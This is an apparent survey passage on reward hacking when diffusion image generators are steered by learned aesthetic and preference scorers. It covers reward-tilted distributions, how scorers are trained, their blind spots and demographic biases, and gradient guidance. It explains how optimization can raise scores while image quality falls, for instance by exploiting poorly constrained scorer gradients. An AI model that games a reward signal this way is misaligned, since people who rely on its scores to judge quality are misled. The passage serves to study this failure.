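# Exploiting learned aesthetic and human-preference scorers through diffusion guidance

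## Diffusion models, reward scores and what it means to exploit a score

A diffusion model is a neural network that produces images by gradually removing noise from pure static. Most current text-to-image generators are diffusion models or close relatives called flow models. A scorer, also called a reward model, takes an image, or an image together with its prompt, and returns one number that should predict how much people will like the result. Widely used examples are the LAION aesthetic predictor, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2. Researchers use scorers to steer generators toward images that score highly. Gentle steering often improves the pictures, but strong steering can produce pictures that score very well and yet look worse, leave out parts of the prompt, or all share one style.

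### From noise to image

Training begins with real images and ruins them. For a clean image $x_0$ and a time $t$ between 0 and $T$, the training procedure computes

$$x_t = a_t x_0 + \sigma_t \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where $a_t$ sets how much of the image survives and $\sigma_t$ how much Gaussian noise goes in. Near $t=0$ the picture is slightly grainy; at $t=T$ almost nothing of it remains. The network receives $x_t$, the time and usually a prompt, and learns to estimate the noise, which amounts to estimating the clean image. Many clean images could have led to the same noisy one, so the estimate with the smallest squared error is an average over all of them, $D_t(x) = \mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t = x]$. At high noise that average is a blur, which causes trouble for any method that has to score an unfinished image.

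Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, proves the identity that turns a denoiser into a sampler:

$$D_t(x) = \frac{x + \sigma_t^2 \nabla \log p_t(x)}{a_t},$$

with $p_t$ the distribution of images at noise level $t$. The gradient $\nabla \log p_t$ points toward more probable noisy images, so a network that can denoise also supplies a direction to move in. (The diffusion literature calls this gradient "the score", which has nothing to do with the number a scorer gives.)

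Generation runs the noising process backward. The sampler draws $x_T$ from a Gaussian, evaluates the network, moves a small step toward the estimated clean image, and repeats, typically a few dozen times. If $f$ is the drift of the noising process and $g$ is the rate at which it injects noise, the deterministic sampler follows an ordinary differential equation (ODE) with velocity $-f + \tfrac{1}{2} g^2 \nabla \log p_t$. The stochastic sampler follows a stochastic differential equation (SDE) with velocity $-f + g^2 \nabla \log p_t$ and adds fresh Gaussian noise at every step. The SDE's gradient term, which moves samples toward more probable images, is twice as large, and the fresh noise offsets the difference. DDIM is the standard ODE sampler, and DDPM is the standard SDE sampler.

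If the network were exact, both samplers would produce the same distribution of images at every noise level, although individual images would follow different paths. Lu warns against swapping one sampler for the other when the path matters. It matters for steering, which intervenes during sampling.

Flow models have a simpler construction. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) analyzes a version in which time runs from noise to image and the partly noised picture is the straight-line mix $(1-t)\cdot\text{noise} + t\cdot\text{image}$. The network learns the average velocity along such lines. Following that velocity means solving an ODE, and here too a matching SDE exists.

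*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) treats the whole sampling loop as one function $x = M_\theta(z)$ from noise to finished image, where $\theta$ is the network's weights. For an ODE sampler, $z$ is only the starting noise. For an SDE sampler, $z$ also includes the noise added at each step, so a 50-step run depends on roughly fifty times as many random numbers. With either sampler, the same $z$ and prompt always produce the same image.

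### Where a scorer can act

Put a scorer $r$ on top of this function and the result is $r(M_\theta(z))$, an expression with three places to intervene.

Gradient guidance works inside $M$. At each denoising step it adds the scorer's gradient, usually computed through an estimate of the finished image, to the update. Noise optimization leaves the generator frozen and searches for a better input, $\max_z r(M_\theta(z))$. Best-of-N, which generates N images and keeps the one with the highest score, is the simplest such search and needs no gradient. Reward fine-tuning changes the weights, $\max_\theta \mathbb{E}_z[r(M_\theta(z))]$, so that ordinary noise yields higher-scoring images. Tang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning needs a new training run for each scorer and has to generalize from a limited set of prompts, while methods that act at generation time work with any scorer and prompt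 but take longer to generate each image.

Neither of the two maximization problems above includes a term for staying near the base model, the pretrained generator before any steering or fine-tuning. If a plain orange square scored highest and the generator could produce it, it would be the correct solution to both problems. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), theoretical analysis suggests that pure score maximization tends toward a distribution concentrated on a single point. If so, the objective itself tends to cause diversity collapse, in which outputs from different seeds or prompts become alike, and even a very good scorer would not remove that tendency.

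### The reward-tilted distribution

The usual repair is to charge for distance from the base model. The common measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a steered distribution $q$ and a base distribution $p$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \int q(x) \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \, dx.$$

The KL divergence of $q$ from $p$, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, is not symmetric. It is zero only when the two distributions agree, and infinite when $q$ gives probability to images that $p$ rules out. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the KL divergence of best-of-N as $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is about 2.5 for the best of 32 samples and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

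The reward-tilted distribution reweights the base model by the exponential of the score:

$$p^\lambda(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(x)\, e^{\lambda r(x)}.$$

$Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, and $\lambda$ sets how much the score counts. With a prompt $c$, the formula uses $p(x \mid c)$ and $r(x, c)$. If two images are equally likely under the base model and one scores a point higher, the tilt at $\lambda = 2$ makes the higher-scoring image $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as the other. At $\lambda = 0$, the tilt has no effect.

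This particular formula is less arbitrary than it looks. Take any candidate $q$ and compute its divergence from the tilt, as Lu does:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p^\lambda) = \int q \log \frac{q}{p\, e^{\lambda r}/Z} = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_q[r] + \log Z.$$

Rearranging and dividing by $\lambda$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r] - \frac{1}{\lambda}\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p^\lambda)\Big).$$

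$\log Z$ does not depend on $q$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is largest exactly when $q = p^\lambda$. Among all distributions, the tilt therefore maximizes the expected score minus $1/\lambda$ times the KL divergence.

The tilt is therefore a standard for judging steering methods. A base model, a scorer and a $\lambda$ together determine one correct distribution, so a sampler can be judged by how well it matches that distribution, without anyone deciding whether the pictures are attractive. The same standard applies to all three places of intervention. For an SDE sampler, the correct guidance adds $\nabla \log \mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda r(x_0)} \mid x_t]$ to the gradient $\nabla \log p_t$ that the network supplies. For starting noise, Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026) show in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* that if one reweights the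 noise by $e^{\lambda r(M(z))}$ and feeds it through a frozen deterministic generator, the images follow the tilt exactly. This works because each noise vector leads to one image, so weighting the noise is equivalent to weighting the images. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty also has the tilt as its optimum, and *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) uses this connection to treat generation-time steering and training under one formula. When two methods aim at the same tilt but return different pictures, the difference comes from their approximations.

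Sampling from the tilt can be hard. One could generate many base images, weight each by $e^{\lambda r}$ and resample, which is exact in the limit of infinitely many images. But if high scores are rare, a few images carry nearly all the weight. In *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) report that for some very simple quadratic scores, no efficient algorithm can sample the tilt even approximately, under standard assumptions of complexity theory.

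They also stress that KL divergence is a choice. They illustrate this with a one-dimensional base distribution that has two equal humps, at $-2$ and $2$, and a score that is highest at $2$. The KL tilt keeps both humps and shrinks the left one to about 11 percent of the total. Using Wasserstein distance, which penalizes how far each sample moves, instead slides the left hump to $0$, where the base model produces almost nothing. The KL version is attractive for image generation because it can only change how often the base model's own images appear.

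KL divergence does not reliably measure how much a generator has been damaged. Gao and colleagues caution against using it to compare how strongly different methods optimize. Some changes to a generator raise the divergence without affecting the score, and small, targeted changes can alter the output a great deal while barely raising the divergence. Sampling exactly from the tilted distribution does not guarantee good images either, because that distribution favors whatever the scorer rates highly, even if the scorer is a poor guide to quality.

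### What counts as reward hacking

Let $u$ be the quality people want, including fidelity to the prompt. Nobody can compute $u$, and human judges can only estimate it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A score $r$ is hackable with respect to $u$ if some change in behavior raises the expected $r$ and lowers the expected $u$. The paper proved that if all randomized ways of behaving are allowed, a pair is unhackable only if $r$ or $u$ is constant. Since practically every scorer is therefore hackable, it is more useful to ask whether a given round of optimization has hacked it.

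*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, which for image generation is naturally the base model. The score $r$ counts as a proxy for $u$ only if the two correlate on the base model's outputs. Hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy leaves $u$ lower than it was under the base model.

A slightly wider definition is more practical for images, because the score can also rise without visible benefit. Tang and colleagues describe such shortcuts, in which optimized images score high but are barely distinguishable from ordinary ones. Reward hacking here means that the expected score $\mathbb{E}[r]$ rises while the expected quality it should measure, $\mathbb{E}[u]$, stays flat or falls. In legitimate improvement, both rise.

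Whether a run counts as reward hacking depends on which two points one compares. In the typical course that Skalse and colleagues sketch, true quality first rises along with the proxy, then collapses while the proxy keeps climbing. A run that stops at the peak is an improvement. A run that stops halfway through the decline still beats the base model, so it doesn't count as hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold, but since the peak its score has risen while its quality has fallen. Both descriptions are accurate, so a claim about hacking needs to state its baseline.

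Neither departure from the base model nor loss of diversity is enough to meet the definition of hacking. An image can be unlike anything the base model usually makes and still be better, so departure is at most a warning sign. $\mathbb{E}[u]$ averages over single images, so a generator that returns the same excellent portrait for every seed has a high $\mathbb{E}[u]$. Diversity collapse therefore counts as hacking only if variety is part of the quality people wanted.

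### Three ways for the score and the picture to part

Rising scores on worsening pictures can have three different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The first possibility is *scorer error on ordinary images*. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, note that designers typically build each scorer to capture one aspect of quality, such as aesthetic appeal or agreement with the prompt, so it is partial from the start. The simplest model of such error, which Gao and colleagues take up under the name regressional Goodhart, sets $r = u + e$ with independent Gaussian quality and noise. Then

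$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid r] = \mathbb{E}[u] + \big(r - \mathbb{E}[r]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{\mathrm{Var}(u) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

If noise and quality vary equally, an image that scores two points above average is on average only one point better, but higher scores still mean better images on average. In experiments on language models, Gao and colleagues saw true reward rise and then fall, so independent noise of this kind cannot be the whole explanation. Systematic errors are more dangerous. If a scorer consistently overrates saturated color, selecting for high scores also selects for saturation, and quality can fall even though every image along the way is of a familiar kind.

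*Extrapolation* is a separate problem. A scorer returns a number for any array of pixels, including arrays unlike anything in its training data, where the number may mean nothing. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens this problem to extrapolation and regressional error to interpolation, and observes that extrapolation failures are harder to foresee because behavior changes sharply. Whether an image requires extrapolation depends on the scorer's training data, which may differ from the generator's. A base model may routinely make images in a style absent from the scorer's training data, and an image that is very rare for a given prompt may still resemble images the scorer was trained on.

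*Sampler overshoot* can occur even when the scorer has no faults. Dandapanthula and Boffi study Gaussian image distributions with a quadratic score, where the exact tilt has a closed formula and there is no learned scorer to exploit. Guidance still pushes samples further than the exact tilt would when it relies on a plug-in estimate, which uses one or a few guessed final images instead of averaging over all possible ones.

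In principle, one can distinguish overshoot from the other two causes by fixing $\lambda$ and asking whether exact samples from the tilt would be just as bad. If they would, the problem is the scorer, or a $\lambda$ too high for a scorer of that quality. If they would be fine, the problem is the sampler. In practice the causes interact, since an overshooting sampler can push images into regions where the scorer extrapolates.

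### The black duck

An example from Tang and colleagues does not fit these definitions neatly. The prompt is "black duck", the score is brightness (the average value of all pixels), and the optimized picture shows a white duck.

The brightness score is calculated by arithmetic and has no training data, so it cannot extrapolate. It always measures brightness correctly, but it does not measure anything about the duck.

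Whether the white duck is reward hacking depends on what the user wanted. If the user only wanted brightness, the picture is a legitimate improvement. If the user wanted a bright picture of a black duck, it is a textbook case of reward hacking. Nearly everything the base model makes for this prompt contains a black duck, so among those pictures the brighter ones are closer to the goal. Brightness therefore correlates with the goal there, as Laidlaw and colleagues' definition requires, but the correlation fails once white ducks appear. If brightness had no relation to what the user liked, it was not a proxy under that definition, and optimizing it was a mistake but not reward hacking.

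Whether a method overshoots depends on $\lambda$. Suppose that one base image in 10,000 for this prompt shows a white duck, that brightness runs from 0 to 1, and that white-duck pictures are brighter than the rest by 0.3, ignoring variation within each group. The tilt multiplies the odds of a white duck by $e^{0.3\lambda}$. At $\lambda = 10$ that is a factor of 20, so an exact sampler would show a white duck about once in 500 pictures, and a method that produced one every time would be overshooting badly. At $\lambda \approx 31$, half of all correct samples are white ducks. Plain noise optimization has no $\lambda$, so there is no tilt to overshoot until someone chooses a value for $\lambda$. Tang and colleagues call the white duck "out-of-distribution" reward hacking. The term is accurate in that the picture lies outside the base model's usual output for the prompt, but it doesn't settle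 whether a faithful sampler would have produced the same white duck at some $\lambda$.

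## What aesthetic and preference scorers are trained on, and what they miss

The brightness score in the black-duck example is an explicit formula. The scorers researchers usually steer toward are neural networks, so one has to infer what raises their scores from the pretrained network they build on, the images and judgments collected to train them, and the training loss.

Most of these scorers start from CLIP, which has one network for images and one for text. The networks map a picture and its caption to vectors pointing in similar directions, and the inner product of the two vectors measures how well the picture and text match. BLIP, the main alternative among the older scorers, also learned from captioned images, but it can feed image features into the text network before comparing the picture with the text.

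### The LAION aesthetic predictor

The simplest scorer in wide use is a linear function of CLIP's image vector:

$$r(x) = w \cdot E_{\text{img}}(x) + b.$$

An aesthetic scorer does not take the prompt as input, so it gives an attractive picture of a duck the same score whether the user asked for a duck or a cathedral.

The idea first circulated on Twitter. RiversHaveWings (2021) fitted a linear regression from the CLIP vectors of a set of photographs to their mean ratings, and found that the weights gave a direction in CLIP's vector space that could make generated images more "aesthetic". So people used this kind of predictor to steer image generation, as well as to rank images, from the beginning.

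LAION, the non-profit behind several large open image datasets, trained the second version of its aesthetic predictor on three collections. Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) holds 250,000 photographs from dpchallenge.com, a photography contest site, most with several ratings from 1 to 10. Simulacra Aesthetic Captions adds ratings of generated images, and LAION-Logos covers images containing text. LAION also tried small multi-layer networks, some of which predicted the ratings slightly more accurately than the linear model. It kept the linear model because the resulting ranking of a huge web dataset looked best "in our subjective view". The predictor's scores therefore partly reflect the preferences of contest photographers and partly those of the few people who chose among the candidate models.

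A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so steps of equal size along $w$ raise the score by the same amount, however far the image vector has already moved. Any limit on how high the score can go has to come from CLIP's image encoder.

LAION also used the predictor's first version to select training images for generators. It published one subset of 120 million images that scored above 7 and another of 8 million that scored above 8. A base model trained on such a subset already tends to produce images the predictor rates highly, before any guidance is applied.

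### From choices to scores

Ratings are hard to keep consistent, since one person's 7 is another's 5. The other scorers learn from comparisons instead: someone looks at two images made for the same prompt and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, turns such choices into numbers. It gives every image a positive strength $s$ and sets the probability of choosing image 1 over image 2 to $s_1/(s_1+s_2)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ gives

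$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2),$$

where $r_i = r(x_i, c)$. Maximizing the probability of all the recorded choices means minimizing the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x_w, c) - r(x_l, c)\big)$$

over pairs with winner $x_w$ and loser $x_l$. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, train their scorer on exactly this loss.

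If one image scores a point higher than another, the model predicts that people will choose it with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. The probability is 0.88 for a gap of 2 and 0.525 for a gap of 0.1. With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the higher-scoring image and 1.31 if they chose the other. If 73 percent of annotators choose the first image, the expected loss is lowest at a gap of $\log(0.73/0.27) \approx 1$. If they all choose it, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so only the network and the training run limit the gap.

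The gap between two images' scores reflects how consistently people choose one over the other, not how much better they find it. Two nearly identical photographs can warrant a large gap if everyone picks the slightly sharper one, while a brilliant picture that divides people may warrant a score barely higher than a dull one's.

This also gives $\lambda$ a concrete meaning. At $\lambda = 1$, the reward-tilted distribution favors one of two otherwise equally likely images by exactly the Bradley–Terry odds that a person would choose it. A reward gap of 1 means that more than a quarter of people would choose the lower-scoring image, but at $\lambda = 10$ the distribution favors the higher-scoring one by about 22,000 to 1.

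### ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2

ImageReward uses BLIP to combine image and text features through cross-attention, then passes the result to a small network that outputs one number. Xu and colleagues took user prompts from the public DiffusionDB collection, each with four to nine generated images. They recruited annotators through a data-labeling company and trained them with written criteria. The annotators rated each image for agreement with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the images. This produced 136,892 comparisons over 8,878 prompts. The paper calls these "expert comparisons", though the annotators were trained labelers rather than artists or critics.

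The model overfitted quickly, and Xu and colleagues got their best results by freezing 70 percent of the transformer layers. It then agreed with the human choice on 65.1 percent of test pairs. This is about the same rate at which two annotators agreed with each other in a separate check on 778 pairs, 65.3 percent. Increasing the number of training prompts from about 1,000 to about 8,000 raised accuracy by only two points.

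Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023, *Pick-a-Pic*) wanted judgments from people who cared about the result, so they built a web app where users typed a prompt, saw two images, and chose one or declared a tie. A new image then replaced the rejected one. To make PickScore, they fine-tuned CLIP-H, a large CLIP model, on 583,747 such examples from 4,375 users. Its score is the inner product of the prompt and image vectors times a learned constant. The training loss equals the Bradley–Terry loss when the user chose an image, and for a tie the target is 50–50, which pulls the two scores together.

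PickScore matched users' choices 70.5 percent of the time, against 68.0 percent for human experts. Kirstain and colleagues call this superhuman, but note that the experts, who were the researchers' friends and colleagues, did not know what the original user had in mind. They also report that PickScore often selects a more attractive image than plain CLIP-H does, though sometimes one that is less faithful to the prompt.

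HPSv2 is also a fine-tuned CLIP ViT-H. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui et al., 2025) describes HPSv2's dataset as 798,000 choices, with prompts cleaned up by ChatGPT and generated images from models no newer than Stable Diffusion 2.0. The annotators judged both image quality and agreement with the prompt, but *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo et al.) says that quality took precedence. Even a scorer that learned those choices perfectly could therefore rank a beautiful image above one that matches the prompt better.

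When annotators only choose the image they prefer overall, their choice doesn't show whether aesthetics, detail or agreement with the prompt decided it. *Learning Multi-Dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, 2024) addressed this by having annotators label 918,315 pairs separately for each of these and for overall quality, and trained the scorer MPS on those labels.

### Scorers built on vision-language models

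Newer scorers replace CLIP with a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input. HPSv3 adds a small output network to Qwen2-VL-7B. Its dataset contains 1.17 million comparisons and covers 16 generators as well as real photographs. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair in most of the dataset. Ma and colleagues took the rest from choices that Midjourney users had made on Discord.

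HPSv3 also changes the loss. It outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each image instead of a single score, treats the score as Gaussian, and averages $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$ over both Gaussians to get the predicted preference. If the means differ by 2, the predicted preference is 88 percent when both standard deviations are zero and about 73 percent when both are 2. A large standard deviation therefore reduces the penalty when annotators contradict the predicted order.

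In HPSv3, the new backbone matters more than the new loss. On HPSv3's own test set, Qwen2-VL-7B reached 76.3 percent accuracy with the ordinary loss and 76.9 percent with the Gaussian one, while a CLIP ViT-H trained under the same conditions reached 63.5 percent.

Other scorers have no added output network. VQAScore is the probability that a vision-language model answers "Yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes. UnifiedReward generates its judgment as text.

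These scorers overlap considerably in how they were built. PickScore and HPSv2 share a CLIP architecture, and ImageReward and HPSv2 share a source of prompts. Ma and colleagues selected HPSv3's real photographs, which represent the upper end of quality, by keeping the top 10 percent in each category according to an aesthetic predictor. This overlap matters when researchers use a held-out scorer, one that played no part in the optimization, to check whether a gain is real, because two scorers with the same blind spot can both give higher scores to images that nobody would find better.

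### What comparisons leave undetermined

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores for images under the same prompt. Adding any function of the prompt $h(c)$ to the score $r(x,c)$ leaves these differences unchanged. If a duck scores 1.2 under one prompt and a cathedral scores 0.4 under another, we therefore can't tell from the scores which is the better picture. The added term doesn't affect steering, because the prompt stays fixed.

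The freedom in how images outside the dataset are scored is more serious. The loss is a sum over a finite list of pairs, so two scorers that agree on every listed image have the same loss, whatever they return elsewhere. On other images, the score depends on the pretrained network and how training happened to adjust it. Such scores are often good enough for images that resemble the dataset, but extrapolation fails farther away because no comparison corrected the scores there. HPSv3's spread is not a guaranteed warning of this failure, because it is learned from the same pairs and nothing in the loss makes it grow on unfamiliar images.

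Even on familiar images, comparisons constrain the value of the score much more than its gradient. Take any scorer $r$, pick a direction $v$ of length 1 in pixel space, and define

$$r'(x, c) = r(x, c) + 0.01 \sin(1000\, v \cdot x).$$

The two scorers never differ by more than 0.01, so no score gap changes by more than 0.02 and no predicted preference by more than half a percentage point. They would be practically indistinguishable on a test set, yet their gradients can differ by as much as 10 along $v$. Trained scorers do not necessarily contain such a ripple, but high preference accuracy doesn't rule one out. Best-of-N uses only the scores, while gradient guidance and gradient-based noise optimization follow the gradient, which the training data constrains much less.

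Kirstain and colleagues tried a loss that, for each prompt, also treated images made for other prompts in the same training batch as losers, much as CLIP's original training does. They expected this to preserve more of CLIP's general ability, but dropped it because accuracy on their test set was 65.2 percent, compared with 70.5 percent without it. The loss they kept penalizes a high score for an irrelevant image only if such an image lost a recorded comparison. Any further protection against such scores comes from CLIP's pretraining.

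### Accuracy on new comparisons

Ma and colleagues tested the main scorers on four datasets of human choices. The figures are the percentages of pairs for which the scorer's ranking matched the human choice.

| Scorer | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward test set | HPSv2 test set | HPSv3 test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H | 60.8 | 57.1 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 56.8 | 57.4 | 76.8 | 59.9 |
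| ImageReward | 61.1 | 65.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 70.5 | 61.6 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPSv2 | 63.8 | 65.7 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| MPS | 63.1 | 67.5 | 83.5 | 64.3 |
| HPSv3 | 72.8 | 66.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

Random guessing scores 50 percent in most columns but 56.8 percent on Pick-a-Pic, because Kirstain and colleagues gave partial credit for ties. The aesthetic predictor therefore performs at chance on Pick-a-Pic.

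On the HPSv2 test set, by contrast, it reaches 76.8 percent and beats ImageReward without access to the prompt. Many of those pairs must be easy to decide on looks alone. A scorer trained on similar pairs can get most of them right by scoring attractiveness, even if it ignores whether the image matches the prompt.

The last column contains images from newer generators, and every older scorer does much worse on it than on the HPSv2 set. HPSv2 falls by 18 points and PickScore by 14. This is probably because modern generators' ordinary output is already somewhat outside the older scorers' training data. Harder pairs are a less likely explanation, since human judges agreed with each other more on the HPSv3 data (76.5 percent) than on the HPSv2 data (59.9 percent). HPSv3's large lead in that column should count for less because the test pairs come from the same collection as its training data.

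Scorers look better when they are used to rank generators. Ma and colleagues report a rank correlation with human judgment across 11 generators of 0.76 for the aesthetic predictor, 0.87 for HPSv2 and 0.94 for HPSv3. Averaging over thousands of images cancels random errors but not systematic ones.

### Counting, position and attributes

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, tested whether scorers can tell what is in a picture. They paired each image with one correct and one wrong caption, so the picture's attractiveness could not decide the answer. Random guessing would score 50 percent on every test.

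| Model | Human preferences | Average of eight visual tests | Same words, different arrangement (Winoground) | Swapped attributes (SugarCrepe) | Positions (WhatsUp) | Counting (CVBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1 | 68.2 | 55.4 | 71.9 | 48.9 | 57.8 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 68.5 | 56.8 | 83.9 | 52.0 | 55.6 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 63.8 | 54.6 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 66.3 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 50.0 | 56.2 |
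| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 76.5 | 66.9 | 72.1 | 85.9 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.6 | 89.4 | 83.4 | 95.7 | 97.0 | 70.5 |

The four older models perform at about chance level on questions such as whether one object is above another. PickScore and HPSv2 have lower visual averages than plain CLIP, although they predict preferences better. If a prompt asks for a cup to the left of a plate, guidance from either scorer does not reliably steer the cup to the correct side, but it still steers the image toward looking more attractive.

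HPSv3 does better overall but scores 12.9 points below Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which Su and colleagues used as a scorer by asking it whether the image was a good image of the prompt. They identify that model as HPSv3's base and attribute the difference to preference training. Ma and colleagues name the earlier Qwen2-VL-7B as the base, so part of the difference may be because the newer model is more capable.

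Their controlled experiments are better evidence. They fine-tuned a single smaller model, Qwen3-2B, on ImageReward's comparisons, and its visual accuracy fell as it learned preferences. Updating fewer parameters barely helped, and averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones did not help at all. Training the probability of "Yes" directly preserved most of the visual ability but lowered preference accuracy by about two points.

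Their explanation splits the score into the part that depends on the image alone and the part that depends on the match:

$$r(x,c) = \bar r(x) + \tilde r(x,c), \qquad \bar r(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c}[r(x,c)].$$

For two images under the same prompt, the gap is

$$\big[\bar r(x_w) - \bar r(x_l)\big] + \big[\tilde r(x_w,c) - \tilde r(x_l,c)\big].$$

Training can widen this gap by rewarding sharpness or a popular style, which increases the first bracket and leaves the second almost unchanged. The aesthetic predictor's success on the HPSv2 test set is an extreme case, because the predictor's second bracket is always zero.

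If the pair is instead one image with a right and a wrong caption, $\bar r(x)$ cancels and only the match between image and caption can reduce the loss. Su and colleagues made such pairs from existing visual question-answering data and mixed them with ImageReward's comparisons in a ratio of about one to three. Their two-billion-parameter scorer reached 66.3 percent on human preferences, close to HPSv3. When it picked the best of 50 images from the generator SD-Turbo, 64.5 percent of its picks passed GenEval, a benchmark for objects, counts, colors and positions, compared with 62.4 percent for the next-best scorer. Even a clear improvement in the scorer's visual ability made only a modest difference to the selected pictures.

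### Detail that the prompt did not mention

A scorer can also undervalue a good picture. Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, had a language model expand short user prompts into richer ones, generated images from the expanded prompts, and checked how scorers rated them as answers to the short prompts. They attribute the low ratings they found to CLIP's matching objective. In their approximation, with $I(v;t)$ the information that image and text share and $I(v)$ and $I(t)$ the totals for each,

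$$\text{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\, I(v)}}.$$

One heuristic for the CLIP score divides the information a prompt and image share by the geometric mean of the information in each. If a prompt and a plain image each carry 10 units and share 8, the result is 0.80. A richer image that carries 20 units and shares 9 covers more of the prompt but gets only 0.64, because the extra scenery counts against it. CLIP doesn't compute these quantities, but the direction fits the measurements. With the same generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, expanded prompts lowered the average CLIP score from 0.340 to 0.326, BLIP's matching score from 0.831 to 0.757, and ImageReward's score from 0.955 to 0.914.

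The effect nearly vanishes for the other preference scorers. HPSv2 fell from 0.277 to 0.276 and PickScore from 22.034 to 22.012. On PickScore's scale, that difference corresponds to a predicted preference of 49.5 percent, almost an even split. The aesthetic predictor's score rose from 6.555 to 6.780. One plausible explanation is that PickScore combines CLIP's penalty for unrequested detail with a learned tendency to score attractive images higher, and that the two roughly cancel here.

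Ba and colleagues also tested pairs, counting the expanded-prompt image as the correct choice over the image that a Pick-a-Pic user had preferred. CLIP got 52.8 percent right, ImageReward 58.0, HPSv2 71.6 and PickScore 75.4. The expanded-prompt images came from newer, stronger generators, which probably helped HPSv2 and PickScore. More importantly, Ba and colleagues set the correct answer when they constructed the pairs, without a human vote on each one. The results show that CLIP- and BLIP-based scorers can give elaborate images lower scores, but how often that is a mistake depends on what the user wanted. Someone who typed "a red cup" may not have wanted an ornate kitchen behind it.

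### Who is in the picture

Abdel Magid and colleagues audited scorers with sets of matched images that show the same scene with people of different apparent race or gender. They standardized the scores and, for each scorer, dataset and prompt, fitted the regression

$$r \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{race} + \beta_2\,\text{gender} + \beta_3\,(\text{race} \times \text{gender}).$$

If these attributes did not affect a scorer's output, their coefficients would be near zero. The researchers also ranked the images within each matched set, which reveals a consistent order even when the score differences are small.

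HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest, and CLIP generally ranked images of Black people last. VQAScore ranked images of White people above images of Black people when the descriptions were positive, and below them when the descriptions were negative. For prompts that named an occupation, scores tracked the share of women in that occupation in US labor statistics. The paper also reports that optimizing starting noise against such scorers changes the apparent race and gender of the people shown.

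The images are not perfectly matched. The generators that produced them may render some groups less well than others, which would affect the scores for a reason other than race or gender. Such a difference in quality would not easily explain why VQAScore's order reverses when only the description changes.

These biases are scorer errors that occur on ordinary images, without any extrapolation. Even small biases can have large effects under strong steering. Suppose a base model shows women in half of its images for some occupation, and a scorer rates those images half a point lower on average than otherwise equal images of men. At $\lambda = 5$, the tilt multiplies the odds of a man by $e^{2.5} \approx 12$, so men appear in 92 percent of the images that an exact sampler returns.

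## Steering each denoising step with the scorer's gradient

Gradient guidance changes a picture while it is still forming, by nudging each denoising step toward a higher score.

### One guided step

Suppose sampling has reached the noisy image $x_t$ for a prompt $c$.

1. The generator estimates the finished image, $\hat{x}_0 = D_t(x_t)$. The sampler needs this estimate anyway.
2. The scorer rates the estimate, which gives $r(\hat{x}_0, c)$. Many generators, including the widely used flow model FLUX, work on a compressed array called a latent, so a decoder first turns the estimate into pixels.
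3. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients when neural networks are in training, carries the derivative of the score back through the scorer, the decoder and the generator. The result, $g_t = \nabla_{x_t} r(\hat{x}_0(x_t), c)$, has one entry for every number in $x_t$.
4. The sampler takes its usual step and adds the scaled gradient.
5. The process repeats from the new, slightly less noisy image.

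Hwang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *NoiseTilt*, write the standard update in essentially this form:

$$x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta(x_t, t) + w_t\, g_t + s_t\, \varepsilon_t .$$

Here $\mu_\theta$ is the center of the base model's own step, $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise of strength $s_t$, and $w_t$ is the guidance weight. A deterministic sampler has $s_t = 0$.

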